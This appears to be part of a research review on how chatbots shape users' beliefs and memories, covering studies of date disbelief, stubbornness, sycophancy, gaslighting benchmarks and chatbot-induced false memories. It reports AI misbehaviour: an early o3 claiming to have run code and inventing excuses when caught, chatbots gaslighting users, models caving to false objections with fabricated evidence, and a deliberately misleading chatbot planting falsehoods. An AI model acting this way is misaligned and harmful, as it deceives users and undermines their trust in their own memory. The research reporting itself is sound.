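Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) examined models' disbelief about the date. The team used 800 prompts asking models to summarise documents dated 2026, and a program counted how often they expressed doubt that it was really 2026. Gemini 3 Flash expressed such doubt after supervised fine-tuning on Google's own data, without reinforcement learning. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not express such doubt after fine-tuning on its own data.

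The two models differ in their original training text, in the prompts used for fine-tuning and in the answers to those prompts. To find out which difference mattered, the team kept the first two fixed and changed only the answers:

1. They took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had learned to predict text but had no fine-tuning.
2. They drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's fine-tuning data.
3. They collected four sets of answers to those prompts. One was the set used to train Olmo, which came from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the other three.
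4. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash on each set and gave every copy the date test.

The copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed the disbelief, unlike the copy trained on Olmo's. Both copies began as the same model and saw the same prompts, so the answers must have caused the difference. The results with Kimi and GLM supported this. A copy's score tended to follow that of its "teacher", the model that wrote its answers, although the copies consistently expressed less doubt than their teachers.

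When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They then looked for prompts that mattered more than others and found them in the 734, about 7% of the total, for which either answer mentioned a date.

| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Disbelief about the date afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
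| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Removed | Gemini's answers | Still present, almost unchanged |

The top two rows show that Gemini's answers to the date prompts were enough to produce the disbelief, and that replacing those answers was enough to prevent it. Deleting them had almost no effect (bottom row), which is surprising because a developer would normally expect to remove an unwanted behavior by removing the examples of it.

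Deleting the date prompts may have a different effect from replacing their answers because Olmo's answers show the model another way to handle a date. If the developer deletes the prompts, the remaining data has no direct examples of what to do with a date, so the model extends what it learned from Gemini's other answers. Google DeepMind describes this as nearby behaviour leaking in to fill the gap.

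The team could not determine why the model still picks up the doubt about dates after filtering. The remaining answers may contain traces of it that are too faint for a filter to detect. Or the model may learn from all the answers together what kind of assistant writes them, and an assistant that writes like Gemini may also tend to doubt dates. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from a teacher's answers even when they have nothing to do with the trait, seems less likely. It requires both models to begin training from the same initial settings, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not.

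A general suspicion of being in a simulation doesn't seem to explain the disbelief either. When the team swapped the answers to 2,327 prompts for which either answer mentioned that possibility, disbelief about the date changed no more than it would have if they had swapped the same number of answers at random. Gemini's tendency to treat the present as hypothetical may therefore come from what it learned about dates in particular.

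The experiment traces the disbelief to the teacher's answers but does not explain how the teacher acquired it. The complaints about Gemini 2.5 are consistent with the disbelief passing from one generation of models to the next. But it may not be specific to Google's models. A reader who commented on the Google DeepMind experiment ran a quick check and found disbelief about the date in Google's open Gemma models, but not much more than in Alibaba's Qwen.

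The test also counts doubts that appear only in the model's reasoning, which a user may never read. The model's task is to write summaries, so nobody argues with it. The test therefore measures how readily a model doubts the date, but gives no direct evidence of how long it would keep up a denial when a user objects.

### Attachment to an earlier answer

A model that first denies something because it has the date wrong can keep denying it because its earlier answer is still visible. Kumaran and colleagues found this effect of a visible answer with their questions about city latitudes. In the full design, they gave Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions, each in 36 versions. Half of the versions hid the model's first answer, and the advice it received agreed with that answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could assign it any accuracy from 50% to 100%.

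When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. Its confidence was on average 21 percentage points higher than it should have been, even though it had received no new information. When the adviser disagreed, the model switched in 85.0% of cases if its first answer was hidden and in 39.2% if it was visible.

Part of this gap could be chance, since a model that is not shown its first answer will sometimes give a different one. The rise in confidence is harder to explain by chance, and the researchers tested several other explanations.

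The researchers first checked whether the model was just copying its earlier answer. They asked which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the planted answer 74.5% of the time but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still processing the question. Another version asked about invented cities whose latitudes all appeared in the conversation. The model still held to its own answers, which suggests that it doesn't do so because a visible answer outweighs knowledge from training.

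Gemma stuck to its first answer because the answer appeared as its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to a different language model and changed nothing else, seeing it no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference small enough to be chance.

If a chatbot keeps denying a user's report, the user could therefore open a new conversation, paste in the denial as another chatbot's answer, and ask whether it is right. The model should then hold to the denial less strongly, although one with the same gap in its knowledge may repeat the mistake. Kumaran and colleagues, whose study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, used multiple-choice questions and leave open whether the effects carry over to ordinary conversation.

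The same study also found the opposite weakness. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have when an adviser disagreed. Agreement moved its confidence by almost exactly the right amount. Suppose a model is 80% confident, or 4 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The correct new odds are 4 × (0.30 ÷ 0.70), or about 1.7 to 1, so the model's confidence should fall to 63% and it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37%, and it would switch.

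A model choosing between two answers should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its first answer. An adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so it should never make the model switch. But when such an adviser disagreed and Gemma could not see its first answer, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%.

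In a normal conversation, where the first answer is visible, the two biases push in opposite directions, so Gemma's confidence after disagreement was only about 9 points too high on average. This near balance is partly luck. In a particular exchange, either bias could easily dominate, leaving the model too stubborn or too quick to give in. That may be why the same chatbot can reject the evidence of a calendar and then drop a claim over an empty box.

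Asking a chatbot whether it is sure may not help much. According to Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, the probabilities a model calculates for its answers track whether they are correct, while the confidence it states in words is closer to a report of how ready it is to commit to them. Most users see only the stated confidence. When ChatGPT told Micky Small that it was "absolutely sure" about the meeting on the beach, this may have reflected how committed the model was to the story.

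Models can also stay confident when challenged with an argument. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen held 60 debates among ten models. After each of three rounds, both debaters privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to about 100. If both ratings are 70, at least one debater is overconfident, so the researchers could detect overconfidence without judging the debate. Prasad and Nguyen found that the models were systematically overconfident. But a debater's task is to win, so the result may overstate how confident models stay when a user is just reporting what happened.

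### Invented actions and their defence

The answers in these experiments were about the world, but a chatbot can also invent something it has supposedly done, as ChatGPT did when it told Allan Brooks that it had reported his case. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, studied this behaviour in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). People and automated programs conversed with an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model could not run code in these tests, but it told users that it had, in one case claiming to have used its own laptop. When users found errors in the results, it defended its claim by inventing explanations, such as having miscopied a number.

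One of several possible causes Transluce suggested is specific to models that reason before they answer. OpenAI's system discarded o3's reasoning after each reply. If a user then asked how o3 had obtained a number, the model could see its earlier claim to have run a program but not the reasoning behind it. It could honestly have answered that it had no record, but a detailed account of running a program fit the conversation better. The human resources chatbot is in a similar position if it cannot see last month's messages.

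This explanation is plausible, but Transluce did not establish how much each cause contributed. The attachment that Kumaran and colleagues measured could also contribute, since the false claim appears in the conversation as the model's own.

OpenAI has since trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate confession after its answer, admitting any rules it broke. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that, in five tests for invented information, the model invented something and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and invented something without admitting it in 2.9%. It therefore confessed to about 93% of its inventions, which suggests that a model can often identify its own fabrications if training rewards it for doing so.

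The model also confessed falsely in 11% of all cases. It had invented nothing in roughly 53% of cases, so it gave a false confession in about one in five of those. A user who received one might drop a true belief. The method also works only if the model has some indication that it is wrong, so it might catch an invented laptop but would probably miss a sincere-looking error about the year.

### Tests that score gaslighting

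Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied gaslighting itself in *Can a Large Language Model Be a Gaslighter?*, asking whether people could make a model gaslight and whether training could prevent it. They generated about 2,000 conversations in which an assistant undermines a fictional user and 2,000 in which it supports the user. They used these conversations to test and retrain three open models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, then scored the replies for qualities such as empathy and for effects such as self-doubt, confusion and self-blame.

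In one exchange, a fictional user who had always played the flute for love of music begins to wonder whether she was really seeking approval. Llama 2 answers that unresolved issues and unconscious motives may be at work. This reply reinterprets her reasons for playing, although the model's only information about them is what she has written.

Certain prompts alone could produce gaslighting replies, and ChatGPT was also susceptible in some set-ups. Fine-tuning on the gaslighting conversations reduced the models' resistance by about 29%. The best protective method combined training on supportive conversations with training on pairs of replies in which one was marked as better. It improved safety by 12% with little loss of helpfulness.

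The tests show that someone can deliberately make a chatbot that gaslights users, as the employer in the earlier example might. They are weaker evidence of how chatbots behave when nobody intends this, because the models were continuing conversations that already contained gaslighting. The models are also old, and the users were fictional, so the self-doubt scores estimate the likely effect of the words rather than measure a change in real people.

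In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models as mental health counsellors. They looked for seven harms, including gaslighting, which they defined as distorting or invalidating the user's lived experience. GPT-4o mini played the clients, using 58 psychological profiles, in conversations of up to ten turns. It also rated each conversation for harm from 1 to 5, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a failure. If a conversation produced no failure, the program revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times.

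On the first attempt, the gaslighting failure rate ranged from 37.5% for MiniMax M2.5 to 90.0% for Gemma 4. After the revisions, it was at least 93% for every model and reached 100% for two of them. These are worst-case figures from a program that kept searching for a failure, so they give little indication of how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

They also depend on a broad definition. In one example rated 2, a client says colleagues are deliberately leaving them out of meetings, and the counsellor acknowledges that this is painful but gently suggests there may be other explanations. Many people would call that reasonable advice. It is a weak challenge by Kirk-Giannini's test, because sensible people often misjudge their colleagues' motives.

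An example rated 4 is more serious. The client reports that their partner reads their messages and now checks their location. The counsellor wonders whether noticing these things so often is part of a pattern in how the client experiences the relationship. This shifts attention from the partner's conduct to the client's perception, although the counsellor has no evidence that the client is mistaken. Both examples come from one of the three combinations of harm and counsellor's role on which human raters agreed least. A failure rate that counts both the same way is hard to interpret.

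The study offers better evidence that such problems develop over a conversation. When the researchers limited the test to a single turn, the failure rate across all seven harms fell from 91.6% to 14.5% for Llama 3.1 and from 98.0% to 16.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, found a similar rise when they tested ten models as AI companions. They wrote 1,300 scenarios covering 13 kinds of harm and had another model play a user who pressed for harmful behaviour. The share of conversations with an unsafe reply averaged 9.8% after one turn and 28.1% after seven. The benchmark has no category for gaslighting, and the closest are manipulation, control and disregard. These three belong to a group of relationship harms, and even the models that did best overall were more prone to this group than to the other harms.

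This rise could occur even if the companions didn't get worse as they went on, because a conversation counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe reply, and longer conversations have more chances to include one. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, about 51% of seven-turn conversations would contain an unsafe reply, well above the 28.1% that Liao, Li and colleagues found. Some scenarios are probably much riskier than others, which would lower the expected figure, so we can't tell from the totals alone whether length makes each reply more dangerous. A test of single replies would miss most of the failures, since 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations became unsafe only after the first reply.

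### The cost of teaching models not to give way

In another group of tests, users "gaslight" models. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy*, asked models 1,013 questions about short videos and then contradicted the models. Some messages flatly denied the correct answer, others appealed to an expert's authority, and others expressed disappointment. The contradiction was always false, so a model that gave in was being sycophantic.

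Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 31.1%, a drop of about 38 points. Qwen3-VL, a large open model, dropped 46 points to 18.0%. Adding an instruction to rely on what the video showed reduced Gemini 3 Pro's drop to about 6 points, but Qwen3-VL's was still 42.

The models often invented evidence for their new answers. Qwen3-VL correctly said that an athlete was indoors, but after a user denied it, the model apologised and described a bright blue sky behind the athletes. This invention resembles o3's copying error, except that it supported the user's version of events. A chatbot's detailed explanation is therefore poor evidence that it has looked again, whether or not it agrees with the user.

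With the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro was better at resisting false contradictions, but it may also have become more likely to reject users who were right. Every contradiction in the test was false, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score for resisting them. About 31% of Gemini 3 Pro's original answers were wrong, and Tang and colleagues could have corrected some of those truthfully to check whether the model listened. They did not, so it is unclear whether the instruction made the model more attentive to the video or only less attentive to users.

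Whether firmness helps depends on how often the people who object are right. Suppose a model gives way to 60% of objections, right or wrong, and training reduces this to 10% for both. Its mistakes are the wrong objections it accepts and the right ones it rejects. If 90 of every 100 objections are wrong, as in a quiz designed to mislead the model, training cuts its mistakes from 58 to 18, because most of the objections it now rejects are wrong. If 90 are right, the same training raises its mistakes from 42 to 82.

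These rates are invented, but the second case is probably closer to a user describing their own morning, words or feelings. Users in sycophancy tests are wrong by design. A model trained on such tests could learn that people who object are usually mistaken, and then apply this when they are usually right. Ma and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B became much worse at correcting its errors after training to resist pressure, which shows that the danger is real for factual questions.

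He and colleagues showed that a model can get better at both resisting pressure and accepting evidence. Developers can check this only with tests that include both justified and unjustified objections, and most benchmarks contain only one kind. Kumaran and colleagues measured stubbornness and surrender in a single design, and the He and Ma teams also tested for both. All three studies used questions whose answers the researchers could look up.

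It is harder to test how models respond to users' accounts of their own experience, because the researchers would need to know what happened. One way round this is to use conversations with a chatbot, which are logged. Researchers could hide an earlier conversation from a model and have some users describe it accurately and others describe it wrongly. The model would have no evidence either way, so it should tell both groups that it has no record of the conversation. It would be too stubborn if it told the accurate users they were mistaken, and too compliant if it confirmed the false reports.

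## Experiments on memory

To test whether a chatbot can change what people remember, researchers show everyone the same film or text, so they know what each person saw. They then let a chatbot introduce something false and test people's memory of the original. The method is about fifty years old, and Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who did much to develop it, co-authored the main chatbot experiments.

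### The misinformation effect

In 1974 Loftus and Palmer showed people film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars had been going. The estimates varied with the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "smashed". *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* describes the three steps that later experiments usually follow: people watch an event, receive an account of it with some details altered, and then answer questions about the event itself. If the account changes a stop sign to a yield sign, many people report having seen a yield sign. Such a change in memory, caused by misleading information received after the event, is called the misinformation effect.

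Psychologists agree that the effect is real but still debate its causes. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026) lists four that earlier researchers proposed. The false detail may make the original harder to retrieve. People who can't remember the original detail may guess, and favour the version they encountered most recently. They may remember the yield sign but forget that it came from the account and not the film, which psychologists call a source-monitoring error. Or they may assume that the researchers gave them an accurate account and base their answers on it.

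In the last case, a person's answer changes although their memory may not. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, tested how much this matters by repeating a well-known 1978 experiment by Loftus. Participants watched a car accident staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, and in a later session saw statements supposedly from other witnesses. Those who had received a false statement about a traffic sign chose the correct sign less often. The researchers then repeated the experiment with four possible answers instead of two, and let participants bet points on their answers, which gave them a reason to report what they remembered. The effect shrank but didn't disappear, so some of the original effect came from people giving the answer they thought the researchers expected. The same is probably true when the misinformation comes from a chatbot.

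Making people remember a whole event that never happened is much harder. In Loftus's "Lost in the Mall" study, 25% of participants reported a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping centre, and 35% did so in a replication published in 2023. But according to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, researchers who re-examined the replication's data found that none of its participants had formed a fully false memory. Many had described real events or expressed serious doubts about the invented details. The chatbot experiments concern details, such as whether a robber had a tattoo, so they provide little evidence about larger replacement stories, such as Micky Small's past lives.

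### A chatbot that questions witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, seem to have been the first to test whether a conversation with a language model can create false memories. They showed 200 people a silent security film, two and a half minutes long, of an armed robbery in a shop. Everyone then played Pac-Man for a few minutes before joining one of four groups of 50:

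- The control group answered no questions at this stage.
- The survey group filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading.
- A scripted chatbot put the same 25 questions to another group, one at a time, without commenting on the answers.
- A generative chatbot, running on GPT-4, put the same questions to the last group and commented on each answer.

The misleading questions presupposed a false detail but were about something else. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the shop where the robbers dropped off the car. The robbers had come on foot, but someone thinking about the camera might not object to the mention of a car.

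After another short break, all four groups answered 25 questions about what they had seen, on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five questions were about the false details, such as whether the participant had seen the robbers arrive by car. An answer above 4 to any of these five counted as a false memory. The groups answered the same questions again a week later.

| Group | False memories on the five questions, same day | One week later |
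|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of answers, not of people. The 36.4% for the generative chatbot means that its users gave an average of 1.82 false answers out of five.

On the first day, the generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than any other condition. The survey and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly, so moving the questions into a chat window seems to have made little difference. The scripted and generative chatbots asked identical questions, so the 9.6-point difference between them must come from the generative chatbot's comments on the answers or from chance. When a participant agreed that there had been a camera, the generative chatbot called the answer correct, mentioned the robbers' car again, suggested that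 the camera had probably filmed the car and possibly the robbers' faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail. The experiment can't separate the effects of this approval from those of hearing about the car a second time.

Chan and colleagues stress that people questioned by the generative chatbot had as many false memories a week later, but the control group's false memories nearly doubled in that time, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. One possible reason is that the memory test itself mentioned the car and the tattoo, which exposed the control group to those details too. After a week, the generative chatbot group still had significantly more false memories than the control group, but its difference from the survey and scripted chatbot groups could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that misleading questions combined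 with approving comments have a lasting effect, but not how much the comments contributed to it.

The scale also doesn't distinguish remembering a tattoo from believing there was one, so a participant who pictured the tattoo and one who just trusted the chatbot could both choose 5.

Chan and colleagues scored confidence in a false memory by subtracting 4 from the answer, so a "definitely yes" scored 3. The average was 1.02 for the generative chatbot group and 0.48 for the control group, which they describe as about twice the confidence. But any answer that counts as a false memory scores at least 1, and the three groups that didn't use the generative chatbot all averaged below 1, so the averages must include some answers that weren't false memories. A group with more false memories would therefore tend to score higher even if it held each of them no more firmly. Confidence in true memories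 barely differed between the groups.

The researchers had predicted that age, gender and education would affect how easily people formed false memories, but found no clear effect. People with less experience of chatbots formed more false memories, and so did people with *more* experience of AI in general. Chan and colleagues suggest that general familiarity with AI might make people less cautious without teaching them how chatbots go wrong. But the two kinds of experience are probably correlated, and including correlated factors in the same statistical model can produce opposite effects that don't hold up in new data.

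### Approval and contradiction in the same experiment

Chan and colleagues describe the generative chatbot as one that agrees with participants and reinforces their answers. Their study is therefore mainly evidence about sycophancy, and it resembles Allan Brooks's case more than cases where a chatbot denies a true report. The chatbot praised participants who accepted the false claim about a car, and they did not have to choose between its account and their own memory.

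The chatbot was instructed to approve an answer that matched either the truth or the planted falsehood, and to describe other answers as "not in line with the evidence" or inconsistent with what most people had said. In one conversation, it asked about a customer threatened by "the robber with the tattoo". None of the robbers had a tattoo, and the participant replied that they weren't sure there had been such a robber. The chatbot answered that this did not match "the records we have", and that a tattoo might have been easy to miss. In a later test, the participant reported seeing a tattoo.

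In this small, clear case, a chatbot contradicted a participant's correct doubt, and the participant then gave up the doubt. The chatbot also supplied a reason for the participant's supposed mistake, as ChatGPT did when it blamed "confusion" over Maduro's capture on misinformation. But this is one conversation, and some people in the control group also gave false answers without anyone contradicting them.

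The participant's change of mind may also have been partly reasonable. Chan and colleagues had introduced the program as an AI police chatbot, and it claimed to have records. A witness who had watched a short film once would have good reason to take real police records seriously. These records were invented, so the chatbot gave the participant false evidence, much as Gregory did to Paula. A denial without any mention of records might have had less effect.

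Chan and colleagues didn't analyse contradicted answers separately, but their published raw data may make this possible. A fair analysis would compare people whose correct answer the scripted chatbot contradicted with people who gave it the same answer and received no comment. If the contradicted group later reported more tattoos, the contradiction would be a likely cause.

### False claims slipped into a discussion

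*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, tested what a malicious chatbot could do by adding small falsehoods to an otherwise accurate conversation. This time the chatbot discussed an article instead of asking questions. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. Each of 180 people read one of three articles, on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, they joined one of five groups of 36. One group did nothing further. Two groups read a summary written by GPT-4o, honest for one and misleading for the other. The last two discussed the article with GPT-4o, which was honest with one group and misleading with the other.

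All participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article. Ten of the points were genuine and five were false. They could answer yes, no or unsure, and they rated their confidence in each answer.

The group that talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. A blog post about the study, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, reports that this group had false memories at 2.92 times the rate of people who had only read the article. The misleading summary had a weaker effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase could have been due to chance.

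The blog post also gives an example of the chatbot introducing a falsehood. While discussing shoplifting, it mentioned a rumour that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked the participant about balancing security and privacy. As with the robbers' car, the question drew attention away from the false claim. A reader might later recognise the claim and wrongly think it came from the article.

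Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found that participants who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their true memories than those in the honest groups. Of these experiments' findings, this comes closest to a gaslighting-like effect, because it concerns doubt about something the person remembered correctly. In the robbery experiment, however, participants who used the generative chatbot were no less confident in their true memories than the control group.

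Group size does not explain the difference well, since the larger experiment found no fall. Its average scores were 2.26 out of 3 for the generative chatbot group and 2.28 for the control group. Given how much individual scores varied, a real fall of more than about 0.14 points is unlikely. The result from the smaller experiment, which had only 12 people per article in each group, could still be partly due to chance.

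The choice of comparison may matter more. Hedrih reports the fall relative to the honest groups, whose summaries and conversations repeated true points from the article. Repetition may have made those people more confident. If so, the misleading chatbot would look harmful partly because it did less to raise confidence. The control group in the robbery experiment had no such repetition. In that experiment, the generative chatbot also told participants that their correct answers matched the evidence, which could have offset any doubt its false details caused.

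The experiments also used different materials. Participants in the robbery experiment had to separate a silent film from later words, and their visual memory of the film could help. Those in the article experiment had to separate words they had read from more words on the same subject. If they noticed that they could no longer tell the two apart, they had reason to be less sure of everything, including the true points, so some of their loss of confidence would be warranted. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters.

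Both experiments tested details that had little to do with participants' own lives. The article experiment tested memory almost immediately after the conversation, so it did not measure lasting effects. Overlapping teams centred on the MIT Media Lab ran both experiments, and no independent group seems to have published a replication of either.

### Edited pictures and shared writing

The same MIT researchers also tested pictures. Psychologists had earlier faked childhood photographs by hand. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) describes one such study, in which half the participants developed complete or partial false memories after seeing a fake photograph and doing guided imagery exercises over three interviews. AI tools can now alter photographs in seconds, sometimes without the owner intending it.

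Two hundred people looked at a set of images and did an unrelated task. They then saw the images again, either unedited, edited by AI, turned into AI-generated videos, or both edited and turned into videos. Videos of the edited images had the strongest effect on memory. According to the MIT Media Lab, people who saw them had 2.05 times as many false recollections as those who saw unedited images, and were 1.19 times as confident in them.

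Such ratios are not a reliable way to rank the experiments, because they depend heavily on how many mistakes people make without any misinformation. In the robbery experiment, people who used the generative chatbot had 3.4 times as many false memories as those in the control condition on the first day but only 1.8 times as many a week later, although the number in the chatbot condition hardly changed.

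Labelling AI-generated content may offer little protection. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* reports that the manipulation works even when people know that AI generated the text or images. It also quotes Pataranutaporn, who led the work on images, as saying, "People don't usually question their own memory." False memory differs from gaslighting in this respect. A person who confidently remembers a car that was never there trusts their memory too much. Loss of self-trust is nearly the opposite problem, and an experiment that counts false memories can fail to detect it.

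People can also lose track of what they contributed to a conversation. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas for solving problems and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they tried to remember where each idea and each sentence had come from. They were worse at this when they had used the chatbot, and worst when only the idea or only the sentence was their own. They also tended to overestimate how well they had done.

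No one misled these participants, so their mistakes came from ordinary use. Such mistakes make it harder to tell, without the chat log, whether the user or the chatbot started a story. Micky Small gave two accounts of how the talk of past lives began, which would not be surprising in someone trying to reconstruct months of shared writing.

In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second security video of a robbery, then had them write a witness statement with GPT. The study compared ordinary GPT with a version that followed a standard procedure for questioning eyewitnesses. Some people using ordinary GPT treated it as a memory coach or asked it for details they might have missed. GPT apparently had no access to the video, so any detail it added would have been a guess.

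With ordinary GPT, people who felt they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote. With the guided version, people's sense of how clearly they remembered matched their actual recall more closely. Those who used ordinary GPT also judged the intruder more harshly, so the tool may affect what people think of an event as well as which details they report. But the study was small and everyone in it used GPT, so it can't show how either version compares with writing without GPT.

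### When the person's memory is right

No published experiment appears to have tested the situation users complain about most directly, in which a chatbot denies an event that a person correctly remembers from their own life. The nearest evidence is on denial by people. In a study reviewed by Otgaar and colleagues, researchers falsely told participants that they had not performed certain actions, and some then stopped believing they had performed them.

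Allan, Oren and colleagues (2021) came closer to studying self-trust in *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI*, though without a chatbot. Participants studied pictures of household scenes for 30 seconds or two minutes, then answered two-choice questions about them. On some questions, they first saw an answer that supposedly came from an image-recognition AI or another person. The researchers had prepared these answers, and half were wrong. After each test, participants rated how reliable their own memory was compared with their partner's.

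People paired with the AI rated their own memory as relatively less reliable than people paired with a human did, even though the researchers had given both partners the same reputation and both were equally accurate. The difference almost disappeared in a second experiment, in which every answer came with an estimate of how likely it was to be right. Chatbots that state their uncertainty might therefore lower people's opinion of their own memory less, provided that the stated uncertainty is informative.

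However, the rating compares people's own memory with the AI, so it could fall because they thought less of their memory or because they thought more of the AI. Participants also saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so they never had to defend a memory they had already reported, unlike the users who argued with Bing and ChatGPT. Whether participants adopted the AI's answers is a question about advice and conformity, which researchers have mostly studied with judgements instead of memories.

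A denial may work less well on personal memories than these experiments suggest, because people usually know more about their own meetings and quarrels than about a short film of strangers, and care more about getting them right. On the other hand, a conversation such as the one Liu and his wife had with the teacher may leave no reliable record, as a film does. An experiment could test this by recording a real conversation and later having a chatbot deny part of it. To detect lost self-trust, the researchers would also need to ask participants how confident they are in unrelated memories, preferably some weeks afterwards.

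### A chatbot that improves recall

Chatbots can also help people remember. For *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) built a chatbot to take short statements from witnesses soon after a crime. Police in England and Wales already try to do this in person, because recalling an event early can make the memory more stable. ChatCharlie asked a fixed series of neutral questions based on police guidance, without suggesting details or judging the answers.

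Ninety people watched a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, 30 of them gave a statement to ChatCharlie and 30 gave one to a human interviewer. The other 30 gave no statement. A week later, an interviewer questioned all of them in detail. People who had used ChatCharlie correctly recalled an average of 56.7 items, compared with 52.5 for those who had spoken to a person and 38.2 for those who had given no statement. The ChatCharlie group was also slightly more accurate than the group that gave no early statement (88.9% compared with 85.2%).

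The benefit probably came from the early practice, since the human interviewer did about as well as the chatbot. The result on invented details is less clear. Dando and Adam write that both groups that gave an early statement invented fewer details than the group that didn't, but in their reported averages, the group without an early statement invented the fewest (0.73, against 0.87 for ChatCharlie and 1.63 for the human interviewer). The numbers are small in every group, and the finding on correct recall doesn't depend on them.

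Participants' confidence in their memories did not predict their accuracy. People felt more confident straight after talking to a human than after using ChatCharlie, although they had recalled about the same amount. This is a reason not to treat a drop in confidence as evidence that someone's memory has got worse.

ChatCharlie and the scripted chatbot in the robbery experiment both asked prepared questions and did not comment on the answers. ChatCharlie helped people remember more, while the scripted chatbot increased false memories because five of its questions contained falsehoods. The harm in these experiments seems to depend on what a chatbot asks and asserts, not on the use of a chatbot itself. Writing down what happened before discussing it with a chatbot is probably a sensible precaution, though no one has tested whether such a record protects people against a chatbot's later denial.

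### Warnings

In many experiments, warning witnesses that what they heard after an event might be wrong has reduced the misinformation effect. The warning can work even when it comes after the false information. It seems to make people search their memory more carefully and consider where a detail came from. The most effective warnings tell people that the researchers gave them false information.

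The experiment by Smołka and Rubínová shows that a vaguer warning may be much less effective. Participants watched four similar films of undercover surveillance missions, then saw a recorded account of the first mission by someone who had supposedly been there. The account contained some new errors and some details from one of the other three films. Before the memory tests, half the participants read a warning that people's reports "can sometimes include mistakes" and an instruction to rely on what they themselves remembered.

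The 298 participants in the analysis first wrote down all they could remember, then answered open questions, and finally chose from lists of possible answers. The warning made a detectable difference only in the last test. When participants had heard a new false detail, they chose it about 25% of the time without the warning and about 16% of the time with it. The warning had no clear effect on errors that came from one of the other films, and it did not increase the number of correct answers.

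Repeated events of this kind resemble regular use of a chatbot. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day has many similar conversations to tell apart, and a false claim about one may include details from another. If the human resources chatbot confuses an approval in March with a refusal in May, a general reminder that chatbots make mistakes may not help the employee much. She would recognise the refusal, since it happened, but would still have to remember which conversation it came from.

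Warnings can also make people too suspicious. In earlier studies reviewed by Smołka and Rubínová, some warned people rejected true details because an unreliable source had mentioned them, which researchers call the tainted truth effect. Smołka and Rubínová did not find this effect in their main analysis, though an additional analysis suggested a small one when participants chose from lists. Their warning also reduced overconfidence, so the doubt it created was at least partly justified.

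A chatbot could give a more specific warning by telling the user which of its earlier statements was false. This would resemble the open disclosure that has worked best with witnesses. The warning would need to be accurate, though. OpenAI's experiment with confessions produced some false ones, and a user who believed a false confession would have a new reason to doubt a correct memory.

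## Experiments on judgement and confidence

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch studied what people do when everyone around them contradicts what they can plainly see. He seated each participant with six to eight others and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. The others were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. His 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of those trials, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023).

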